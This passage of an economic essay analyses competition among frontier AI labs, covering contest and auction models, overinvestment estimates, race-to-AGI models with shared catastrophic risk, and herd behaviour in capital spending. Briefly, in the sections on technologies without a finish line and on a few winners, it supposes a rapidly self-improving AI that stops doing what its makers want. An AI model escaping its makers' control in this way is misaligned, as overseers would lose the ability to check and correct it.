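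Economies of scale are a more ordinary route. Training a model is expensive and running it is comparatively cheap, so a lab with more customers has a lower cost per customer. Suppose each lab spends $20 billion a year developing a frontier model, and the whole market brings in $100 billion a year above running costs. At most five labs can cover their development costs. If those costs triple while the market only doubles, at most three can. Korinek and Vipra see this as a growing tendency towards natural monopoly, but the market may also grow faster than the costs, and they do not claim to know which will grow faster.

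Lock-in looks weaker than it was for social networks, because a ChatGPT user gains little from other people using ChatGPT. User data helps improve models, but Korinek and Vipra say it isn't the main source of better quality, and extra data can help a laggard more than a leader if the value of additional data declines quickly enough. Habit probably protects the leader more than user data does. User data may become more important, though. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training directly on users' feedback might help closed labs dominate one technical area, leaving behind the models that anyone can download.

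Companies that already own a cloud business can also reserve scarce chips for themselves and put their AI into software that customers already use (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). But several companies can do this, so these advantages favour a small group over a single winner.

The last route is force. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Someone with that much power would not need to win customers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would be enough to gain such a lead. Very advanced AI might easily defeat an opponent that had only today's systems, but not one that was a single step behind. Spies could also steal the leader's model, because labs can't yet stop well-resourced states from doing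 so. A state that thought it was about to lose might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

### How close the followers are

In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, according to Korinek and Vipra. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three only 17 months after its founding. When users compared models head to head, OpenAI's best model had a 55.3% chance of beating Google's and a 57.7% chance of beating Anthropic's, which ranked fourth.

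More recent evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The research group Epoch AI found that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. By this measure, no company's public models can be more than a few months ahead of everyone else's.

Other estimates give a longer lag. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, it has always been between six and 18 months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the smaller figures probably understate the gap. Labs also keep some of their best models to themselves. If a lab were extending its lead by using AI to improve AI, the first signs would appear inside the company, and these comparisons would miss them.

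OpenAI originally limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in. This reportedly allowed Microsoft up to $100 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019. A limit that high matters only if a company might make extraordinary profits. OpenAI dropped the limit in May 2025, saying that one dominant AGI effort no longer looked likely. That explanation was convenient for investors, but it fits the facts, because OpenAI had lost the clear lead it held in 2023.

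Competition has also kept prices down. The cost of a given amount of output from OpenAI's models fell by 92% in less than 20 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023, and Korinek and Vipra report that labs' prices in 2024 barely covered the cost of running the models. Firms that sell nearly the same thing have a reason to undercut each other until the profit is gone, and Meta was giving its models away. The situation had changed somewhat by 2026, when Anthropic reported positive cash flow for the first half of the year. A lab can evidently earn money while rivals are close behind, but that is still very far from collecting most of the world's income.

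Low prices now do not rule out a monopoly later. Korinek and Vipra note that many digital platforms also went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses. Then most competitors gave up, and one or a few survivors began to collect monopoly profits. So many companies had entered the market because they hoped to be among the survivors.

Governments are another obstacle. A data centre can't be moved abroad quickly, and the state where it stands can tax it or take it over. Trammell and Patel argue for a steeply progressive global tax on capital, which they consider essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality after full automation. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out what it earns. Any of these would leave the winning company with less wealth. But they all depend on the state remaining stronger than the company, and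 Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AGI firms could acquire overwhelming political power. A government that waited until one company had most of the wealth might therefore be unable to act.

### Technologies without a finish line

Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay written before GPT-5, points out that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but his descendants do not rule the world and every developed country has electricity. Henry Ford also got rich, but Toyota still started making cars later. The essay compares AI to the stealth bomber, because a country that falls behind still has planes, though somewhat worse ones. It treats nuclear weapons as different because a country either had them or didn't.

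These examples are stronger evidence about countries than about companies. A chief executive may care a lot about whether their company ends up like Ford or like one of the many carmakers that disappeared, even if the balance of power between nations never changes. A monopoly on electricity would also have been worth less than a monopoly on AGI, which could do nearly all human work. Online search, which is newer than any of the earlier examples, has had a dominant company for two decades.

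The essay makes an exception for AI that rapidly improves itself. A country six months behind might then find overnight that its rival had fusion power and starships. According to the essay, this scenario is doubtful because compute often limits progress. The essay adds that an AI that rewrote itself many times in one night would give its makers no chance to check that it still did what they wanted. The rapid self-improvement that would best allow one lab to leave the others behind would therefore also make that lab most likely to lose control of its system.

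### A few winners

A sole winner therefore needs four things to happen. AI has to speed up research enough to turn a lead of months into a decisive one, rivals have to fail to copy or steal the system, states have to leave the owner alone, and the system has to keep obeying its owner. If these conditions were independent and each had an even chance, the chance of all four would be about 6%. But they are not independent, because an AI powerful enough to meet the first would help its owner meet the second and third, and would make the fourth harder to meet. Nobody can reliably estimate the real chance, but it does not have to be high to influence a leader who thinks in terms of the spending rule and values the prize at tens of trillions of dollars.

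There may also be no lasting winner among the labs. If open-weight models stay a few months behind and most customers find them good enough, labs will struggle to charge much more than their costs, and the gains will go to users and the owners of compute. The rising cost of frontier models and the advantages of companies that already own chips, cloud platforms and customer relationships make this outcome seem less likely.

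The most plausible version of the premise is that a few companies will share a very large part of AI's profits, with the lead changing among them and governments taking a share. That gives an AI leader good reason to spend heavily to be among those companies, but much less reason to fear that one rival will capture most future wealth, unless AI begins to improve itself much faster than others can copy it.

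## Models of why competitors overspend and accept danger

A company may spend $200 billion to improve its chances of winning, only for its rivals to do the same and leave everyone's chances unchanged. Even in the simplest economic model of a contest, sensible firms can spend most of what the prize is worth. Several economists have recently added the possibility of a catastrophe that would ruin every competitor, and they disagree about whether it would restrain the firms.

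### A contest for one prize

Suppose that n firms compete for a prize worth V, and that each firm's chance of winning equals its share of everything the firms spend. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. A firm that spends x while its rivals together spend R can expect a profit of

V × x / (x + R) − x

It should keep adding money until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected winnings. That happens when

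V × R / (x + R)² = 1

If the firms are identical, they all spend the same amount, so R is (n − 1)x and the condition becomes

x = (n − 1)V / n²

Together the firms spend (n − 1)V / n, and each expects a profit of V / n². With four firms and a prize of $1,000 billion, each firm spends $187.5 billion and the total is $750 billion. A one-in-four chance of the prize is worth $250 billion, which leaves each firm an expected profit of $62.5 billion. Extra rivals make each firm spend less, but the total rises towards the full value of the prize:

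| Firms | Each spends | Total | Expected profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250bn | $500bn | $250bn |
| 4 | $187.5bn | $750bn | $62.5bn |
| 10 | $90bn | $900bn | $10bn |

The four firms would all be better off spending $10 billion each, because their chances of winning would be the same as before and each would expect a profit of $240 billion. But if three of them kept to this, the fourth would do best to spend about $143 billion, which would give it an 83% chance of winning and an expected profit of $684 billion. Each firm can work this out about the others, so they have little reason to trust a promise to hold back unless somebody enforces it.

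A leader can call such a contest wasteful and still be right to take part, because every firm has a positive expected profit when it enters. When the contest ends, three of the four firms have lost everything they spent, a total of $562.5 billion. This outcome fits Altman's 2025 prediction that somebody would lose a phenomenal amount of money.

In this model, doubt about the prize reduces spending. If everyone thinks there is only a 50% chance that the prize exists, it is worth $500 billion on average, and each firm spends $93.75 billion, half as much as before. The earlier spending rule gives a different impression because it applies to a fixed sum that a leader either spends or doesn't. In a contest, firms choose the amount, so they spend less as their confidence falls. If this model describes AI leaders, those who keep raising their budgets must think that the prize has become more likely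 or larger, or that they have something else to lose.

A firm that would lose L if a rival won spends as though the prize were V + L. Suppose each of the four firms would lose $200 billion of existing business to a winning rival. Each now spends $225 billion and has an expected profit of minus $125 billion, which is a quarter of the $1,000 billion prize, less three quarters of the $200 billion loss, less the $225 billion spent. It still competes because staying out would cost it $200 billion. Firms can therefore race at an expected loss even when the model includes no catastrophe and they judge the odds correctly.

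Firms buy more equipment when it can be reused. If a data centre keeps half its value whatever happens in the race, each dollar of construction puts only 50 cents at risk. With no L, each of the four firms would then build $375 billion worth instead of $187.5 billion, and its expected profit would still be $62.5 billion. Pichai and Zuckerberg both reassured investors that surplus capacity could be put to other uses. In a contest, every firm that expects this has a reason to build more, so the industry as a whole still has as much money at risk.

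### When the biggest spender always wins

In the contest above, a firm that spends less than its rivals can still win by luck. In an all-pay auction, the highest spender always wins, and the others still pay their bids.

No fixed budget is stable in such an auction. A firm that expects its rival to spend $600 billion would spend slightly more, and a firm that expects to lose would spend nothing. The firms therefore have to be unpredictable. With two equal firms and a prize of $1,000 billion, each is equally likely to spend any amount from zero to $1,000 billion. A firm that spends $300 billion beats its rival 30% of the time, so its expected winnings are $300 billion, the same as it spent. Every other amount in that range also breaks even on average. Together, the firms spend an average of $1,000 billion, the full value of the prize, and half the time they spend more.

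So far, the AI race looks more like a contest partly decided by luck, since OpenAI's early spending did not secure its lead. If AI began to improve itself so quickly that a small lead decided the winner, the race would become more like an auction. The prize would be larger, but the firms might expect to spend all of it on the race.

### How much of the AI build-out is excess

When firms compete for a prize of fixed value, nearly all their spending is wasteful from their point of view, because they could agree to keep the same chances of winning while spending almost nothing. But real data centres also serve customers. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) compares what firms invest with what the technology returns to society. It is a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and its views are not necessarily those of the BIS.

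In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, firms compete over time for a few dominant positions, and they can borrow and own stakes in one another. Rungcharoenkitkul sets the model's parameters to match company accounts and disclosed deals. With these parameters, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient level, rising to about three times where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices bring in few extra purchases. The excess is probably larger in that case because new computing capacity mostly takes sales from rivals or pushes down the price.

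If companies spend 1.5 times the efficient level, meaning the level that is best for society, a third of their spending is excess. At three times that level, two thirds is excess. The four largest builders expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026, so the excess would be roughly $240 billion or $490 billion if these ratios applied to that year. A company can invest too much by this standard while doing what is best for its shareholders, and firms can build too much AI even if it is very useful.

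These figures are estimates of how large the excess would be if firms were competing for a few dominant positions. They can't show that this is why firms invest. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) says only that the race "may be partly driven by the perception" that a few companies will dominate.

A contest should also be less wasteful if it has several winners. Suppose the $1,000 billion is split into two equal prizes. Four firms each choose one budget, and the three that miss the first prize compete for the second with the money they have already spent. Each firm then spends about $146 billion, for a total of $583 billion, compared with $750 billion when there is a single prize. If a few companies will share AI's profits, which seems most plausible, they still face pressure to overspend, but less than in a race for a single prize.

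The BIS report uses Rungcharoenkitkul's model to compare two scenarios across total AI investment of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. In the first, AI earns all the revenue that firms hope for. In the second, productivity is half as high and some of the financing disappears. The sector's surplus (revenue minus investment and debt payments) shrinks as investment rises and can become negative in adverse scenarios. Spending is already on course for the top of the report's investment range. If the four largest builders spend $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald thinks likely, and then hold their budgets steady, they will have spent about $4.7 trillion from 2026 to 2030.

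Debt and circular financing make a disappointment more dangerous. In circular financing, a chip maker or hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI lab, and the lab commits to buying chips or computing from the investor for several years, so the investor's money comes back as revenue. According to the BIS, companies disclose the terms of these deals poorly, and borrowers may pledge the same asset more than once.

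If a lab ran short of money, a supplier that had invested in it could lose both a customer and the value of its stake. The big cloud companies already depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic. *The AI investment race* finds that one firm's failure can spread to others, especially when the network of deals is more concentrated.

Firms in debt may also have to sell equipment in a hurry. AI hardware is specialised, so the likely buyers are other AI companies, which would be short of money at the same time. A firm that built $375 billion of data centres because it expected to recover half their value could lose nearly all of it in a fire sale. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, larger booms end in deeper busts, and firms that rush to commit money early make a bust more likely.

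### Moving first

Preemption means acting early, before it would otherwise be profitable, so that a rival does not get there first. Under uncertainty, a firm normally does better to wait, because it can find out whether a technology works before it commits money it can't recover. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) reviews how economists have changed this advice for races. If the first mover wins most of the market, each firm tries to move slightly before the other, until leading is worth no more than following. But Helen Weeds showed in 2002 that enough uncertainty can make both rivals wait.

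An established firm may have the most reason to move early. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 billion a year, but it and a newcomer would each earn $30 billion if they shared the market. The newcomer would gain $30 billion a year by entering, while the monopolist would lose $70 billion, so the monopolist will pay more for the new technology. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in a 1982 article, which *The AI investment race* cites. It fits a company like Alphabet, which has a dominant search engine to protect.

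### A catastrophe that strikes everyone

Tan applies the idea of preemption to the moment when a competitor could deploy AGI. The paper's two players are sovereign agents, and Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but argues that the result would also hold among more players, including companies. Let V be the value of AGI, q the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player, I the cost of deploying, and S the follower's share of the value. The leader can expect

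(1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

and the follower can expect

SqV − (1 − q)D

Both lines contain the same loss, (1 − q)D, because a catastrophe strikes the follower as hard as the leader. When a player compares leading with following, the loss drops out. Leading is better whenever

(1 − 2S)qV > I

and the size of the catastrophe makes no difference.

Suppose a safe AGI is worth $1,000 billion to the leader and nothing to the follower. AGI costs the leader $100 billion to deploy, has an 80% chance of being safe, and would cost each player $10,000 billion if it went wrong. The leader's expected loss is then $1,300 billion and the follower's is $2,000 billion, so leading is $700 billion better. If the loss from unsafe AGI doubles to $20,000 billion each, the expected losses rise to $3,300 billion and $4,000 billion, but leading is still $700 billion better.

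In this example a player prefers leading to following once AGI is worth more than $125 billion, but leading has a positive expected value only if AGI is worth more than $2,625 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper limit to $5,125 billion but doesn't change the lower one, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

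The comparison leaves out a third possibility, that neither player deploys. Both would then get zero, which is better than losing $1,300 billion. Tan excludes this outcome by assuming that the race is already under way and that the rival will go ahead. In an earlier model by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, players make this choice before the race begins. According to Tan, cooperation in that model is stable when the cost of misaligned AGI (AGI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of moving first.

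Tan also contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits usually survives, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait. In Tan's AGI race, a player that waits faces the same danger as before and gives up its chance of winning.

The result also depends on the follower's share of the value. In the example, leading would be better by only $60 billion if that share were 40%, and following would be better if it were 45%. Since several labs are only months apart and a few may share the profits, the reward for deploying first could be much smaller than Tan supposes. Tan expects the follower's share to be close to zero because AGI would give its holder military, political and economic dominance.

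In one part of Tan's model, fear of catastrophe makes players hurry. A player who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to lead, worth D multiplied by the perceived difference in safety. If the player puts its own chance of safety at 80% and the rival's at 70%, this incentive is worth $1,000 billion, as much as AGI itself in the example. Tan calls it the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the people who most fear a disaster may be the most eager to go first, provided that they trust themselves more than their rivals, whether or not that trust is justified.

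*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model where each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. A bigger market can make the race worse for every firm in it, because reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firms only below a critical market size. Above that size, they race even though the expected payoff is negative.

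In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they joined the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". More firms make the race more dangerous, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size.

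### When a lab's own speed adds to the danger

A lab may be able to reduce the danger by slowing down, even if its rivals do not stop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Slower labs have more time for safety research before each new level of capability, but they spend more months exposed to the systems they already have. In Gan's calibration, the extra safety knowledge matters more than the longer exposure.

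In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the businesses of all three. Each lab therefore maximises its chance of survival, multiplied by the value of its business and its chance of winning a commercial prize, with a discount for arriving late. Gan compares this race with a shared limit on all three labs, set at the level that is best for them together. Under that limit, the takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

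Two forces make the labs go faster than the common rule would allow. One is the contest, because arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning. A lab that is one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of the prize instead of one in three. The other is the shared hazard. A lab that speeds up endangers three businesses but counts only the danger to its own. Gan removes each force in turn:

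| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both forces | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts the danger to all three | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan also expresses the two forces as a hurdle, which is how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a lab will accept the delay. Under the common rule, the hurdle is 0.25% a month, which only compensates the labs for getting their money later. For a racing lab it is about 8.3%, of which 0.25 percentage points come from the delay in getting money, 0.5 from ignoring the danger to others and 7.5 from the contest.

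How much of the added danger comes from the contest depends on which force Gan removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 points that separate racing from the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If each lab first starts counting the danger to all three, the risk drops to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The average of the two shares is 65%.

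Competition and undercounting the danger multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as though every reward for speed, including the reward from the contest, were three times as large. Removing either force also takes away much of the other's effect, so the blame assigned to each depends on which is removed first, and no single division is correct.

The split also depends on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is:

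| Assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed | Contest's share if removed first | If removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the top of a range. At 25%, the shared hazard explains slightly more than the contest on average. If the risk is below about 11.8%, labs that discount the future and ignore the danger to others would put more than half their computing into research even without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Gan reasonably argues that the risk of a takeoff at full speed should be higher than these general estimates, but there is still a lot of room for disagreement about how much the contest matters.

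The 18 months are also an assumption. Gan takes the length of the full-speed takeoff from the same AI Futures Project example, then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose to put 50% of their computing into capability research. The model therefore shows how strong a contest would have to be to produce such a race, but it doesn't show that labs are in one. If the takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no contest, however strong, would make the labs choose 50%.

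If only two labs were in the same contest, the takeoff would last almost 28 months and the risk would be 53%. With four or five labs, it would last less than 15 months and the risk would be 81%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more firms mean more risk. However, their firms divide a fixed pool of resources, while each lab added in Gan's model brings its own computing.

In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs decide, so the model can explain how hard labs push with the computing power they have, but not why companies build data centres. Tan's model is about when to deploy a system. Of the recent models, only Rungcharoenkitkul's directly addresses how much companies invest, and it doesn't include existential danger.

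### Whether greater danger slows the race

Tan concludes that no catastrophe is bad enough to deter a player who expects its rival to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that firms do hold back when the danger is great enough. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can end both firms' profits, but only once the more advanced firm passes a safety threshold. Its probability depends on how far ahead of safety that firm has gone.

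Let g be the speed of safety research, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. The outcome depends on where the hazard of racing, averaged in a suitable way, lies relative to two limits:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. The extra growth from going at full speed is worth more to them than the safety they give up.
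- Between that limit and (1 − g)α, they may race or they may both keep pace with safety research. Slowing down is worthwhile if the rival does the same, but not otherwise.
- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer stable. The leading firm would gain from slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, which falls between these limits. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced, so it races if it expects its rival to race. If both firms expected each other to slow down, they would, and both would be better off. The outcome in this middle range therefore depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Secrecy can undermine the expectation that both will slow down, because a firm that can hide its progress for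 long enough builds up a lead before its rival responds.

The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when one firm stops. In Tan's model, the rival deploys a system that is just as dangerous, so stopping prevents nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the danger comes from the most advanced system, so a leader that stops reduces it immediately. Gan's is in between, since each of the three labs contributes a third of the hazard when all go at the same speed. If one lab slowed to the pace of the common rule, the risk would fall from 75% to 57%.

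The most accurate assumption probably depends on a company's position. A lab six months behind the leaders can plausibly argue that stopping would change almost nothing. The leading lab can't argue this so easily, because nobody else has yet built the system it is about to deploy. But if a rival would build the same system three months later, the leader's restraint would delay it by only three months. Tan's assumption, which also suits anyone who wants to keep going, would then be fairly accurate for everyone.

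Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. They argue that racing increases the danger and makes opponents more likely to race, so it may not serve even a selfish player's interests. Tan treats the rival's decision as settled, which rules out the possibility that racing influences it.

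None of these models requires firms to care about the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster matters to a firm only because it ends the firm's profits. Leaders who also cared about everyone else's losses would slow down under a wider range of conditions. In Tan's model, caring about others would not help if the losses were the same whoever deployed first.

### A commercial prize is enough

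In the basic contest, the firms want only money. The same is true in Gan's model, where the prize is commercial leadership, and in Rungcharoenkitkul's, where firms compete for dominant market positions. These models produce a race even though no one in them wants power over what AI does. They show that a race for control would be possible, but they are not evidence that leaders want control.

The models can represent a desire for control as a larger prize or a larger loss. Suppose the founders of all four competitors value control of the winning system at $200 billion, on top of the $1,000 billion it would earn. Each competitor would then spend $225 billion. They would spend the same if they cared only about money and the prize were worth $1,200 billion, or if each stood to lose $200 billion of existing business by losing the race, so an observer could not tell these cases apart from the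 budgets alone.

An older model, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, has a separate term for how much a firm minds a rival's victory. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Firms can gain speed by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster. The term is called enmity and written e. If n evenly matched firms compete, each can expect a payoff of

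safety × [1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n]

where safety is the chance of avoiding disaster and the prize is worth 1. With three firms and a 90% chance of safety, a firm with no enmity expects 0.9, because it is just as happy for a rival to win. With an e of 1 it expects 0.3, because a rival's victory is worth nothing to it. The higher e is, the more a firm gains by cutting precautions to win. But a firm might have a high e because a rival would take its customers, and the model would look the same as if its founder could not bear to let someone else control AI.

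Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Races as Innovation Contests*, find that the competing teams' goals and the existence of a second prize may both matter. A second prize would more easily satisfy someone who wanted profit than someone who wanted sole control.

The basic contest also suggests that one founder's desire for control would raise spending at the founder's firm but lower it at rival firms. Suppose four firms each value the prize at $1,000 billion and spend $187.5 billion. If one firm's founder instead valued the prize at $2,000 billion because it brings control, that firm would spend about $490 billion. The other three would cut their budgets to about $122 billion each because their chances of winning had fallen. Total spending would rise from $750 billion to about $857 billion, with the founder's firm responsible for the whole increase. In this model,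 a founder's desire for control can explain why one company spends far more than its rivals, but not why the rivals keep up.

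## Herd behaviour and fear of missing out

AI leaders may keep racing because of herd behaviour or fear of missing out, which journalists often conflate. Herd behaviour means copying others, either because their actions seem informative or because being wrong with others is safer than being wrong alone. Fear of missing out means investing to avoid regretting a missed gain or ending up poorer than those who shared in it.

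Herd behaviour means copying rivals who seem better informed, which a leader might do without caring how rich anyone else became. Fear of missing out does not depend on learning from rivals, so a leader who already knew the exact odds of success could still feel it. Both motives differ from those in a contest, where a company matches its rival's spending because the rival's spending lowers the company's chance of winning.

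### Copying a rival who may know more

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 people choosing between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and 99 of the 100 tips favour B. The one person with a tip for A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second person has a tip for B but can tell that the first had a tip for A. The two tips cancel out, so the second person relies on the 51% chance and also chooses A. The second person would have chosen A with either tip, so the third learns nothing from that choice and goes to A for the same reason. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

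Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) called this process an informational cascade in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade starts when people's best choice is to follow those who acted before them, whatever their own information suggests.

The same thing can happen to companies. Suppose an AI project is equally likely to be good or bad, and each firm does a private study that is right two times in three. The firms decide one after another, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the studies behind them. The first two firms get favourable results and invest. If the second firm would have stayed out after an unfavourable result, the third can work out that both studies were favourable. The third firm's own study is unfavourable, but it cancels only one of the favourable ones. That leaves a two-in-three chance that the project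 is good, so the third firm invests against its own evidence, as would any later firm with an unfavourable study.

If the project is bad, there is a one in nine chance that both of the first two studies are wrong. A cascade can also start later, after early studies have disagreed and cancelled out. With enough firms, a bad project sets off a wave of investment one time in five. If the firms shared their studies, each extra study would make a mistake less likely, but in a cascade the hundredth firm knows no more than the third did.

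These figures depend on what an undecided firm does. In the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, it tosses a coin, so the second firm's investment is weaker evidence. The third firm then puts the chance that the project is good at five in nine, which is still high enough to invest, and a bad project starts a cascade of investment two times in seven.

Cascades are fragile because they rest on so little evidence. In the example, a hundred firms may have invested, but only the first two decisions revealed any information. If a public report as reliable as one private study were unfavourable, a firm whose own study was also unfavourable would be undecided. A second such report would keep it out. *Herding Through Booms and Busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) uses a model of the whole economy to show that this kind of herding can produce a boom and then a bust when a new technology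 is unproductive but investors' early information about it is too optimistic.

The example also assumes that a firm either invests or stays out. But AI companies announce budgets in dollars, so a firm with an unfavourable study could invest less and thereby reveal its doubts to everyone else. Critics of the early models argued that herds disappear when investors can choose how much to invest or can see market prices. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, argue that herds still form in both cases if the model doesn't assume that investors move in a fixed order.

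### What the cloud companies can see for themselves

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft all began to raise their AI spending substantially in 2023. They may have been copying one another, or each may have been responding independently to ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Apple saw both ChatGPT and its rivals' spending but made no comparable increase. This is some evidence against herd behaviour that draws in every company, though Apple may have held back because it has no cloud business to defend.

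A firm whose own information is reliable enough won't join a cascade. In the example, the odds are four to one that the project is good after two favourable decisions, so a third firm with an unfavourable study should refuse to follow if its studies are right more than 80% of the time.

Large cloud companies probably know their own market for the next year or two at least that well. Molly Alter, a partner at the venture capital firm Northzone, says in *The AI industry is running on FOMO* (Field, 2025) that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had all said they were short of capacity. Google Cloud's revenue then doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026). A company that is turning customers away can see that demand exists without looking at what its rivals do.

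According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026), for new capacity to pay for itself, each year's AI revenue must cover the cost of the equipment spread over its useful life, the running costs and a return on the capital invested. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years, pays $15 billion a year to run it and needs a 10% return. It must earn $45 billion a year ($20 billion + $15 billion + $10 billion). If reliable customers have committed to that amount for all five years, the company can ignore what its rivals think. But if it has orders for only two years, it has to guess its revenue for the other three, and a rival's confidence may influence that guess.

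So copying can influence long commitments more than short ones. Companies can learn a lot from their order books about demand in 2027, but very little about demand in the 2050s, when some of the leases now being signed will end.

The four cloud companies' reports of strong demand are also less independent than they look, because so many of their orders come from the same two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. If the first two firms in the example had relied on the same study, the third should count that study only once, and its own unfavourable study would bring the chance back to 50%. If it counted the shared study twice, it would invest with too much confidence.

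The companies can watch each other closely. Field describes how Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta held earnings calls in the same week of October 2025 and all told investors to expect higher spending the next year. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes a loop in which more commitment brings more confidence. This comes close to a cascade, since the companies' confidence grows partly from their own spending.

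Most of Sequoia Capital's argument is about competition, however. The firm imagines a company that has no rivals and is certain AI will be as transformative as the internet. Such a company would take its time, because the design of data centres keeps changing. It would wait for some revenue, test its cooling systems and put power plants in the right places. On this view, optimism about AI would be enough to make companies build, but they build so fast because of rivalry. Each time Microsoft spends more, Amazon has a reason to keep up, even if it learns nothing from Microsoft's decision. Subhani's phrase for the build-out, "a game of chicken nobody can quit", also describes rivalry more than imitation.

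Earnings calls weaken cascades in one respect, because they reveal results as well as decisions. In the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, a mistaken cascade lasts because later firms see only what earlier firms did. When firms can also see the evidence behind those decisions, enough evidence against them eventually changes their minds. Alphabet's rivals can read its cloud revenue every quarter, so they would find out within three months if it stopped growing.

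Cascades therefore probably do little to explain why companies build capacity that customers are already waiting for. They more plausibly explain beliefs about things nobody can yet check, such as how much computing the world will want in the 2030s or whether superintelligence is close.

### The safety of being wrong together

Managers may also copy one another when they learn nothing by doing so. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who want the labour market to think well of their judgement. Able managers tend to notice the same things, so a manager who goes against the others looks less able. If everyone makes the same bad investment, observers are more likely to blame bad luck. A manager can therefore do best by ignoring strong private evidence, although society then loses the benefit of that information.

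Scharfstein and Stein held that reputational herding occurs only if able managers receive more closely correlated information than other managers do. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* shows that managers in the same model herd without that correlation in all but degenerate cases. Reputational herding therefore requires fewer special conditions than Scharfstein and Stein thought.

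Suppose a hired chief executive thinks the AI boom has a 30% chance of succeeding. If they join and it fails, they lose only one unit of reputation, because everyone else joined too. If they stay out and it succeeds, they lose five. The expected loss is 0.7 units from joining and 1.5 from staying out, so the executive joins a boom that they expect to fail. They would join whenever they put the chance of success above one in six. If they also lost five units for a failed investment, as they might if they had invested alone, they would join only if they put the chance above one in two.

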